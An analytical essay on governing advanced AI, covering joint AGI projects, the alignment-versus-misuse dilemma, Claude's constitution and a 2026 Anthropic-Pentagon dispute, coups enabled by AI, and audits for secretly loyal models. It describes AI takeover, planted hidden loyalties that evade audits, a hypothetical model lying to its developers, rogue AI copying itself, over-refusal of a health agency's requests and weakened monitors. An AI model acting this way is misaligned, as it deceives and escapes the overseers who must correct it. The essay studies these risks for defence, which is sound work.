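The United States would be unlikely to accept one vote per country for AGI, because a group of much smaller states could then overrule it. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Those terms are easy to accept because a discovery about particles rarely gives anyone a weapon, but an AGI project would have to keep its most important results secret, and its members would know that those results had military uses.

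*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest monopoly of the three. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other training runs above about 10^24 operations, a limit low enough today to affect many modest-sized companies. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, its systems would be cut off from the internet, and its scientists would face prison for leaking secrets. It would build more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe.

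MAGIC's members would share the benefits, but Hausenloy and colleagues set no rules for voting or leaving and do not address whether governments would agree to the ban. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" and would allow innovation once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial. This does not settle what happens if the leaders disagree with the experts.

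| Model | Who votes | Who runs the machines | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries, mostly in proportion to investment, with 52% for the US | Private companies under contract, with half the computing in the US | The draft treaty does not say |
| CERN | Each member state has one vote | The laboratory's own staff | Any member that gives notice |
| MAGIC | Not specified | The consortium, in a neutral country | Not specified |

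A project with unclear rules would be hard to control later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as a way to let AI development continue cautiously after an agreement to restrict it. The paper warns that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single member.

Rendall and colleagues compare these monopolies to the 1946 American plans for international control of atomic energy. Under the plan Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, the United States would have given up its bombs only once international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, and the plan failed. A country with the best AI would face the same argument over whether to hand over its models before or after other countries had proved they would keep their promises.

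### Five members and one set of computers

Suppose five countries share a project and hold 40%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10% of the votes. If 60% is enough to pass a proposal, the four smaller members can outvote the largest, but only if they stay united. If the country with 10% changes sides, the other three have only 50%. The largest member can build a winning coalition more easily, because it needs only 20 more points. If the treaty required more than 60% instead of at least 60%, the largest member would have a veto.

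A two-thirds rule still gives the largest member a veto, because the other four have only 60% of the votes between them. But that member would also need more support to pass its own proposals.

| Votes needed | Can the other four outvote the largest member? | Whose support the largest member needs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes, if all four agree | The member with 20%, or any two others |
| Two-thirds | No | Any two others, except one with 15% and the one with 10% |

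A small member might reasonably prefer either rule. The 60% rule lets it help overrule the largest member, but also lets the two largest govern without it. The two-thirds rule makes it harder for the largest member to act without broad support, but lets that member block any change, including a halt to a dangerous training run.

Now suppose that all the computers are in the largest member's territory. Under either voting rule, the members would share the authority to decide, but the host would have physical control of the computers. Under the 60% rule, the other four vote to stop a training run and the host refuses. The vote is legally binding, but the host's police guard the building and its power stations supply the electricity. The others can withhold money, recall their scientists and stop selling chips, but these measures might take months to have much effect, and the training run might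 finish first. Under the two-thirds rule, the vote would fail and the host could continue without breaking the treaty.

Owning a share of a plant abroad has failed to guarantee access to its output before. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France. Iran's revolutionary government stopped paying after 1979 but later asked for its share of the uranium. France never delivered any, and the two countries settled their financial dispute in 1991. France had good reasons not to send Iran enriched uranium, but a host country will usually have some reason to withhold what a partner is owed.

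The members could divide the computers among themselves in proportion to their votes. The four smaller members would then have 60% of the chips and could carry on without the largest, provided they also had a copy of the model and people able to run it. The largest member would have much less to gain from breaking the rules. But every extra site would give thieves another target, and one of the reasons for having a single project was that it would be easier to protect.

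To address this problem, Forethought's plan would give the leaders of every founding country switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These measures have the same trade-offs as split keys for chips. Encryption also protects a stored model better than one in use, because the computers running a model usually need an unlocked copy in memory. The host might be able to take that copy unless the hardware kept out even its own operator. The other founders would therefore have to use their switches early, perhaps on suspicion alone, and halt a project they had paid for.

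Allies have more influence before they build anything together. Forethought suggests that the countries supplying chips and chipmaking equipment could threaten to withhold them to get better terms. This leverage might weaken once the host country had enough chips to build AGI. A small country would therefore do better to insist on having some of the computers on its own soil from the start than to accept a promise to move them there later.

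The right to leave also benefits the host more than any other member. If the country with 10% leaves, it loses its vote and perhaps its access to the AI, whereas a departing host would still have the computers. A treaty could require the host to delete the model when it leaves, but the other members would have to trust it to do so.

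## Training AI to obey, and training it to refuse

A treaty can specify who may give an AI system orders, but whether the system follows them depends on its training. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which lowers the risk of misalignment but also makes the systems more useful to people with bad intentions. Developers can train a model to refuse some orders, even their own, but a model that can overrule people is harder to correct when it is wrong.

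### The AGI alignment dilemma

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung call this conflict the "AGI alignment dilemma". An AGI with goals its designers did not intend might take power from humanity, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. An AGI that does what its operators want would not do this on its own, but its operators might tell it to. The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want. People with a near-monopoly on it could then have far more power than any existing technology provides.

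A would-be dictator needs an AGI that follows orders reliably through a long plan. An AGI that ignored orders would be dangerous, but nobody could use it to seize power.

Some critics doubt that a misaligned AGI would seek power. One objection is that extreme power may be hardly more useful than a moderate amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system could take extreme power with little effort, and that more resources always help achieve an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure", unlike a limited one such as "have fun tonight". Another objection is that an AGI may act on a collection of learned habits instead of planning towards one goal. They answer that planning is too useful for an AGI to lack it, and that the habits can include grabbing power. These replies make the danger credible but don't show that it is likely, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't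 claim that they do. They also concede that a misaligned system with limited goals and little planning might pose much less risk.

### Whose goals, and for how long

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the size of the tradeoff depends on what developers build. In their view, the meaning of "alignment" does not make the dilemma inescapable.

Developers choose an AI system's alignment target, the group whose goals the system follows. If the target is a company's board, the system gives no weight to anyone else, and the board can use it against other people. Including everyone whose interests matter morally would solve this problem in principle, because nobody would be left outside the target to exploit. But people's goals conflict, and a developer would still have to decide how the system should combine them.

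Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might respect human control enough not to take over, yet be too unreliable to carry out a tyrant's long plan. Or it might obey well enough to carry out one catastrophic order and still be liable to take over.

A system can also follow its target's goals as they stand at one time (static alignment) or as they change (dynamic alignment). Suppose a president's AGI adopts the president's goals in 2030, including a commitment to hold elections, and in 2032 the president decides to cancel them. A dynamically aligned system would adopt the new goal and help, while a statically aligned one would keep the 2030 goals and refuse. But the static system would also refuse to help a president who had realised that one of the 2030 goals was a mistake. Static alignment therefore carries more risk of misalignment but less risk of misuse than dynamic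 alignment.

Nobody yet knows whether today's methods produce the dynamic kind or the static kind. Training a model to follow whatever instructions it receives looks dynamic, while training it on a fixed set of preferences looks static. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave the question to future experiments.

### What training gives to users and to designers

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Constitutional AI works similarly, except that an AI model gives the feedback, guided by written principles. In representation engineering, a more direct method, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with a trait such as honesty,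 then strengthen or weaken it to change how the model behaves.

Developers usually use feedback to train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty benefit every user, including one who wants to make a poison, and only the harmlessness training teaches the model to refuse that user. A small amount of further training can undo the harmlessness training. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) acknowledges that its method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

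How much each method helps a bad actor depends on the access they have:

| Way of changing a model's behaviour | Access it requires | Who usually has that access |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that get round the safeguards | Asking the model questions | Any user |
| Further training on feedback | Fine-tuning the model | The developer, and customers to whom it offers this |
| Editing internal representations | The model's internal activity | The developer, and anyone who has the weights |

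Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in 2025 that they saw no compelling reason to expect that developers would become able to prevent misuse by users. The classifiers around Fable 5 have held up well against paid attackers, which suggests that hard work can at least make misuse harder.

Classifiers can't stop designers from misusing a model, because designers can switch them off. Designers can also retrain a model that started out safe, or give it a hidden loyalty. Good character or supervision may restrain them, but the supervisor could be a government that wants to use the model for its own ends. The paper calls misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario.

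The argument's comparison between aligned and completely unaligned AGI is a little artificial. A completely unaligned AGI would be very hard to misuse, but it would also be very hard to sell, because customers want a model that does what they ask. Nearly every advanced system will therefore be aligned to somebody, and the choice is among kinds of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't recommend giving up on alignment. They want more work on methods that prevent takeover without giving anyone fine control over a model's behaviour. One candidate is robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a model's own designers.

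They admit that they examined only a few techniques in a young field and that their conclusions are speculative.

### Social measures that lower both risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more optimistic about laws and institutions. They look for "uniform improvements", measures that lower either the risk of takeover or the risk of misuse without raising the other. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, mandatory outside risk assessments, clearer liability for harm, and requiring companies that rent out computing power to know who their customers are. Outside assessments that help to prevent a takeover, for instance, would not obviously help a tyrant.

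This is convincing for liability and outside assessments, but too hopeful about the race. A single national project would end the race at home, and an antitrust exemption would let rivals slow down together, but both would give a small group more power over everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recognise this problem when they discuss the release of model weights, where concentrating control raises one risk and distributing the weights widely raises others.

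They also argue that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. If someone released a system that was able and determined to overpower humanity, no institution could stop it. A person who misuses AI still needs a motive, access and resources, and others may notice what they are doing. Institutions matter more than in a sudden takeover if humans lose control gradually, for example because each company hands decisions to AI to keep up with its rivals.

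Companies have a financial reason to align their models to paying users, even at the expense of safeguards. They also have an interest in models that favour the company. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore want developers to document how they balance the interests of the company, its users and everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents that partly do this.

### Refusing even the developer

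Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Under it, Claude should refuse any request to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes this passage and finds the document's approach to conscientious objection its most striking feature.

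The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. A model that refuses in this way could restore some of the protection lost when AI agents replace officials who might have leaked an order or resigned. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic supplies a separate version, Claude Gov, to national security agencies, which are among the customers best placed to abuse power.

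OpenAI leaves less to its models' own judgement. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* lists three broad goals, one of which is to "prevent our models from causing serious harm to users or others". But the company does not want a model to use such goals to decide which instructions to obey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training models to do this would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model should use the goals only when a more specific rule is ambiguous.

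OpenAI limits its own power mainly by making public promises. For example, it has promised never to use the hidden instructions it gives ChatGPT to make the model deliberately less objective. A model trained to refuse illegitimate orders might still refuse them after people inside the company had decided to break such a promise, but only if it could recognise that the orders were illegitimate.

### What happens when the model is wrong

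An order to freeze a politician's bank accounts might be part of a coup, or it might enforce a court judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives a million sensitive orders like this, of which 100 are illegitimate, and that it judges 99% of each kind correctly. It would refuse 99 illegitimate orders but also about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of its refusals would be justified.

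That could still be worthwhile if a refusal merely sent the order to a human official. Catching 99 abuses would justify ten thousand extra checks, and anyone planning an abuse would again need a person willing to carry it out. But it would be a disaster if the model acted on its suspicions, for example by locking officials out of their own systems.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes not undermining legitimate human oversight Claude's highest priority. Claude may decline a task, but it should not resist a legitimate decision by Anthropic to shut it down or replace it.

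This limits the damage from a mistaken refusal, but it also weakens the protection. People who had seized control of Anthropic could retrain Claude before giving their order. If Claude resisted any retraining it considered illegitimate, it would hinder those people, but it would also hinder honest engineers trying to repair a fault in its judgement. No wording of the rule can remove this conflict, because Claude would have to decide what is legitimate using the judgement that might be faulty.

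Faulty judgement can also be hard to recognise. In the online discussion of *Claude’s new constitution*, a commenter imagines that Anthropic catches Claude lying to its staff. Claude explains that it lied to protect humanity and had no time to persuade the staff instead. Some of them believe it, so the company never agrees that Claude's training has failed. A model with a flat rule against lying to its developers could not excuse the lie this way.

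Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* objects to giving Claude the discretion of a human professional. It argues that professionals earn that discretion by being accountable, whereas Claude has no licence to lose and nobody bears the consequences of its bad decisions. The claim that nobody bears the consequences is overstated, since Anthropic loses customers if Claude refuses too often. But that pressure only discourages refusals, because a person whom Claude wrongly helped to abuse power would have no reason to complain.

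### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was over limits in the company's terms of use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

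In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, according to the August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to give way, or the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

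Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the courts disagreed.

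| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, by 2 to 1, September 25 |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, under the other law |
| Effect | Blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of military contracts |

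On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The government's main argument is about who commands the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's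 leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, which would be alarming in the middle of a battle.

The appeals court majority found the Pentagon's concern reasonable and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude had already rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

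Anthropic answered that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought a company openly enforcing its own restrictions did not pose the kind of risk for which the law allows blacklisting, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

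The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. The San Francisco court found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The two limits existed only in the contract, so the model would have kept working if the Pentagon had broken them. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also tested each new version before using it. A model might still refuse a task because of its training, as the health agency's did. The risk of refusal is a reason to test a model thoroughly or buy another one, but a weak reason to treat its maker as a saboteur.

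### Who may set and remove the limits

The government is right that a private company should not decide how the country fights its wars. But Anthropic could not have decided that, because the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere, and Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors would never claim a veto. The Pentagon had much more power over Anthropic. If Hegseth's order to contractors had stood, Anthropic would have lost customers across the economy over a disagreement about one contract. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, was right that the Pentagon may choose its supplier but may not punish a company for criticising it.

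The appeals court was more willing to trust the Pentagon during a war. In April it refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That description leaves out the effect on other companies. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the later ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A developer that fears such punishment has a reason to train its models to obey, which would make it one of the coerced designers that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about.

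Limits set by one company are also easy to get round. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", and within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it. A company can also drop its own limits when it needs money.

The Pentagon's standard of lawful use is weak in a different way, because it protects people only as far as the law does. If surveillance law has not caught up with AI, an agency could legally watch a large part of the population. Congress would be better placed to set both limits. Its rules would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and voters could replace the people who wrote them.

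Refusals trained into a model are harder for a legislature to supervise than a contract, because the developer can change them with each new version. A writer in Lawfare asks what authority gives a company's document constitutional force. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, but points out that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changes or must approve them. A government that wanted Claude to stop refusing would have to persuade or compel whoever makes that decision inside Anthropic. If it succeeded, the public might find out only when Anthropic published a new version of the document.

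## Guarding against human power grabs and AI takeover together

Someone who controls a model's training can make the model serve their own goals, and a model that only pretends to follow its training could pursue goals that nobody chose. Some researchers see these two dangers as one problem, in which AI gives a person or a machine more power than anyone else can check. If they are right, the same measures might guard against both.

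*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes the problem in three parts: an actor gains power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches that power so that nobody can contest or reverse it. Their examples are mostly governments and companies, but a rogue AI system would fit the definition just as well.

### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people could use AI to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them. Most of their soldiers would refuse to take part and expect their comrades to refuse too, a protection that military AI could remove.

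One risk factor is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. During a crisis, a head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their developer might train them to follow both the law and the commander, without settling which comes first. Stead and Hobbs add that loyal AI systems could replace the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who might turn against a ruler.

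An AI system with a hidden loyalty might appear to serve an army while working for the head of the company that built it. That executive could order AI researchers to plant the loyalty in the next generation of models, which would pass it on until it reached military systems. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle open loyalties. Hidden ones need technical defences because they are meant to escape that scrutiny.

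xAI's model Grok 4 is a real example of what a hidden loyalty might look like. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025 the model was found to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called the behaviour unintended. If so, it was not strictly a hidden loyalty, because someone has to cause that on purpose, but users could not have told the difference from the answers alone.

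The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few people might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Executives could demand unmonitored access to make themselves more productive, and officials could demand it in the name of national security.

Forethought combines all three in an invented scenario. In 2030, Nathan Reeves runs a single American AI project and gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears, as many people would, that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he asks an AI adviser that nobody else can use what to do. On its advice, he makes every later system secretly loyal to him. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

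These risks depend on AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, but AI has since begun to take over researchers' work, as it does in the scenario. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still made the most important decisions.

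When Davidson presented Forethought's findings online, he set the two dangers side by side:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People build superhuman AI | People build superhuman AI |
| 2 | It is misaligned and wants power | A small group controls it |
| 3 | It takes power for itself | It takes power for the group |

Any measure that stops AI from taking power for anyone, including itself, would prevent both AI-enabled human power grabs and AI takeover. A human power grab can also lead to an AI takeover. A coup leader might rely on an AI system without realising that it is misaligned, and the system might win power for the leader and later take it away.

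### Hadshar's table and Ammann's checks and balances

Power can become concentrated without anyone planning it. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar uses a two-by-two table to sort the possibilities by whether AI systems or people end up with the power, and whether someone sought it or it emerged without a plan.

| | AI systems end up with the power | A few people end up with the power |
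|---|---|---|
| Someone sought it | A misaligned system seizes control | A president uses loyal AI to cancel elections |
| Nobody planned it | Companies hand one decision after another to AI to keep up with rivals | AI replaces workers, and its owners collect the income |

Hadshar treats both distinctions as matters of degree, and she sees no obvious reason to prefer human concentration of power to AI concentration, or unplanned concentration to planned. How fast power concentrates is a separate question from whether anyone planned it. Politicians could spend ten years deliberately dismantling a democracy, while highly persuasive AI might spread without a plan and confuse everyone within months.

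She has two reservations about using the table as a general account of AI risk. First, she finds narrower categories more useful than a single broad one. Second, humans may lose power without it becoming concentrated, if it ends up spread among many AI systems. That outcome could be disastrous for people, and measures against monopolies would not prevent it.

Hadshar's notes grew out of exchanges with Nora Ammann, who thinks the main cause of the danger is that AI undermines existing checks and balances. Hadshar explains the idea in her own way and warns that Ammann would probably put it differently. She counts the law and elections as formal checks. Money and military force are also checks as long as many people have some of each. Softer checks include access to information and the fact that truth is often more convincing than lies. AI could make some actors so powerful that none of these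 checks holds them back, and losing one check makes the others easier to remove.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how this could happen in a country that still holds elections. In this scenario, political parties choose their candidates using biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. A small group of very rich people decides foreign policy and investment, and the formal checks that remain no longer restrain anyone.

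One commenter on Hadshar's notes replied that Norway became rich from oil without becoming noticeably more authoritarian, which suggests that a wealthy democracy could survive a large increase in income from AI. But Norway is only one country, and oil never made up close to 95% of its economy. Its government still needed Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

Ammann's account is appealing because it applies to both people and AI systems. Neither an executive with a vast AI workforce nor a misaligned system running the same workforce would depend on voters, employees or soldiers. But many checks work because people fear prison or disgrace, and nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would fear either.

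### Audits for hidden loyalties

An alignment audit is a search for hidden goals in a model. Auditors can question the model, inspect its internal activity, and read its training data and code. An audit might reveal a loyalty that an executive planted or a goal that arose by accident, so audits could in principle reduce the risk of both human power grabs and AI takeover. Recent experiments suggest that audits are still unreliable.

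Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 on about 60,000 invented conversations to make them secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models learned to encourage users with extreme views, even towards violence, when acting on those views would help that politician, and to behave normally otherwise. They encouraged the user in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this, but in at most 1% of conversations where a different politician stood to benefit.

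The researchers then questioned the models using five methods, with 30 attempts for each combination of model and method. They varied how much the auditor knew in advance.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals or loyalties | 0% |
| Also what kind of conversation triggers this one | 0% |
| Which politician the model served, but not the trigger | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method |

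The last result is better than it looks, because an auditor can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 30 attempts have about a 96% chance of exposing the loyalty. But the auditor has to suspect the right person first. When Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with at least seven times as many harmless ones, the success rate never exceeded about 3%, even when the auditor knew which politician it was.

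Auditors could test a model for secret loyalty to each person on a list of suspects. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, such as company leaders and senior officials of several governments, and 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. Testing 25 people against 100 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 50,000 conversations. Testing 2,000 people would take four million. A large company could probably afford the shorter search, but the real trigger might not be among the 100.

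Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each training set. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven rated most worrying were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three rated most worrying was. Finding even one planted conversation can justify an investigation. However, other researchers have passed hidden traits to models through data that looks harmless, so a skilled attacker might avoid this check.

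Other hidden behaviours are also hard to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. On the models hardest to audit, its average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

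Even these figures are generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses and one correct guess counted as success. A regulator with ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would still have to find the right one. Repeating the audit would help less than the average success rate suggests, because the investigator misses some hidden traits much more often than others. It found models' hidden concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16, so it would probably miss that bias again. Three runs would raise 35.5% to about 73% only if the misses were independent.

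The investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But the planted behaviours came from narrow training, which may make them easier to find than goals that develop gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams of human auditors found a model's hidden objective. However, Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from "Hacker-Opus", a deliberately misaligned model.

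Audits should work better against human plotters than against accidental misalignment. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives several reasons. Defenders can plant loyalties themselves and learn what traces the process leaves. A plotter has to tell AI researchers what to do, so a company can monitor those instructions. A plotter who is caught can lose access for good, whereas the next training run may produce another misaligned model for the same reasons as the last. Models from different companies are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same person, so they can check one another's work, but they might all be misaligned in similar ways. This cross-checking would fail if one company pulled far ahead, which the author thinks is more likely than not.

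### AI that follows the law

A coup is illegal, so an AI system that refused all illegal orders would refuse to take part in one. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes the proposal, agents should reject illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. The proposal builds on existing law about human agents, who remain responsible for crimes they commit on an employer's orders.

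In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI agents should be verified to obey the law, even when someone tells them not to, before governments entrust them with official power. Developers can change the refusal rules they write for their own models, but only a legislature or a court can change a law.

The rule would also forbid most of what a rogue AI would need to do to take over, such as breaking into computers or stealing money, but this adds little protection against AI takeover. If training can reliably make a system law-abiding, the system was unlikely to attempt a takeover anyway. If the training fails, the system will ignore this rule along with the others. The rule is more useful against people plotting to seize power, because it limits what an otherwise obedient system will do for them.

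Some actions that help a coup are legal. Forethought points out that planting a hidden loyalty may not be illegal, so developers would have to prohibit it separately. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires. A patient leader with a majority could also change the law before giving the order.

Laws written for people may also fit AI systems badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of many AI agents learning to get around financial market manipulation rules that legislators designed for human traders. Many crimes also depend on intent, a concept that courts cannot easily apply to an AI system.

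Verification is the hardest part. Lamerton and Roger's models behaved badly in at most about one in 40 conversations that resembled the trigger but lacked a key condition, and they behaved almost exactly like the original models on ordinary requests. An agency could easily test such a model on thousands of routine orders and certify it as law-abiding, because the tests would have to include the situation that triggers its hidden loyalty.

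### Approval by several people

Requiring several people to approve a sensitive use of AI would bring back some of the cooperation that coups have always needed. Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. One way is to put many junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general needs their cooperation. Another is to let large groups of weapons act together only after several people agree, possibly with a court able to veto the order.

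Similar rules could apply inside AI companies. Several people would review each change to the training code, separate teams would control different stages of development, and no one could work alone with a model that lacks safeguards. These rules would also stop a misaligned AI agent from starting a training run or weakening its own monitoring without human consent.

That protection depends on whether people understand what they are approving. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week and that people read about 50 of them. Only one or two records in every thousand are flagged, so people read at most about one in a million. As AI agents do more work, reviewers have to choose between approving work they don't understand and passing the review to more AI.

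Even with the best tool, the investigator in AuditBench missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs. Three officials relying on the same audit would all make the same mistake, much as split keys for chips fail together if one flaw affects every device. In another of Forethought's invented scenarios, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses. The hacked adviser tells everyone that the coup has broad support and is already under way, and nobody mounts serious opposition.

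Advisers from different companies would make such a plot harder, and Forethought recommends using several suppliers for military AI. The monitoring software also needs protection from tampering. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety classifier, while leaving it strong enough to pass ordinary attack tests.

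### Partisan overseers and slow emergencies

Political loyalty among inspectors can ruin a defence against coups while doing much less damage to a defence against misalignment. An inspector loyal to the president might search hard for an AI's hidden loyalties to a company but ignore its loyalties to the president. The same inspector could still be useful against a rogue AI, because no political faction wants one in charge.

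In the online discussion of Forethought's report, one participant described, without endorsing it, a cynical prediction that leaders would respond to fears of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. *AI Integrity* (2026) raises a related problem with government tests for political bias, since officials have to decide what counts as neutral and such judgements easily become partisan. Forethought's remedy is to give information to legislators from all major parties as well as to the executive, which makes a secret bargain harder.

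Rules against coups can also slow the response to a rogue AI. Suppose a rogue system is copying itself through government networks, and engineers need approval from three departments and a judge before they can use a powerful hacking model to stop it. If approval takes six hours and the number of copies doubles every half hour, there will be about 4,000 times as many by the time the engineers can start.

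One partial solution is to let a single person stop an AI system but require several people to start a dangerous one. Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. This would help against both human power grabs and AI takeover, but an off-switch cannot stop copies that have escaped to other people's computers. Fighting those copies may require starting something dangerous quickly, which the need for several people could delay.

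An emergency exception would help with that, but a usurper could abuse it. Forethought tentatively proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, except against foreign invaders and AI systems. A president who wanted to destroy a rival's AI could declare it rogue and claim the exception.

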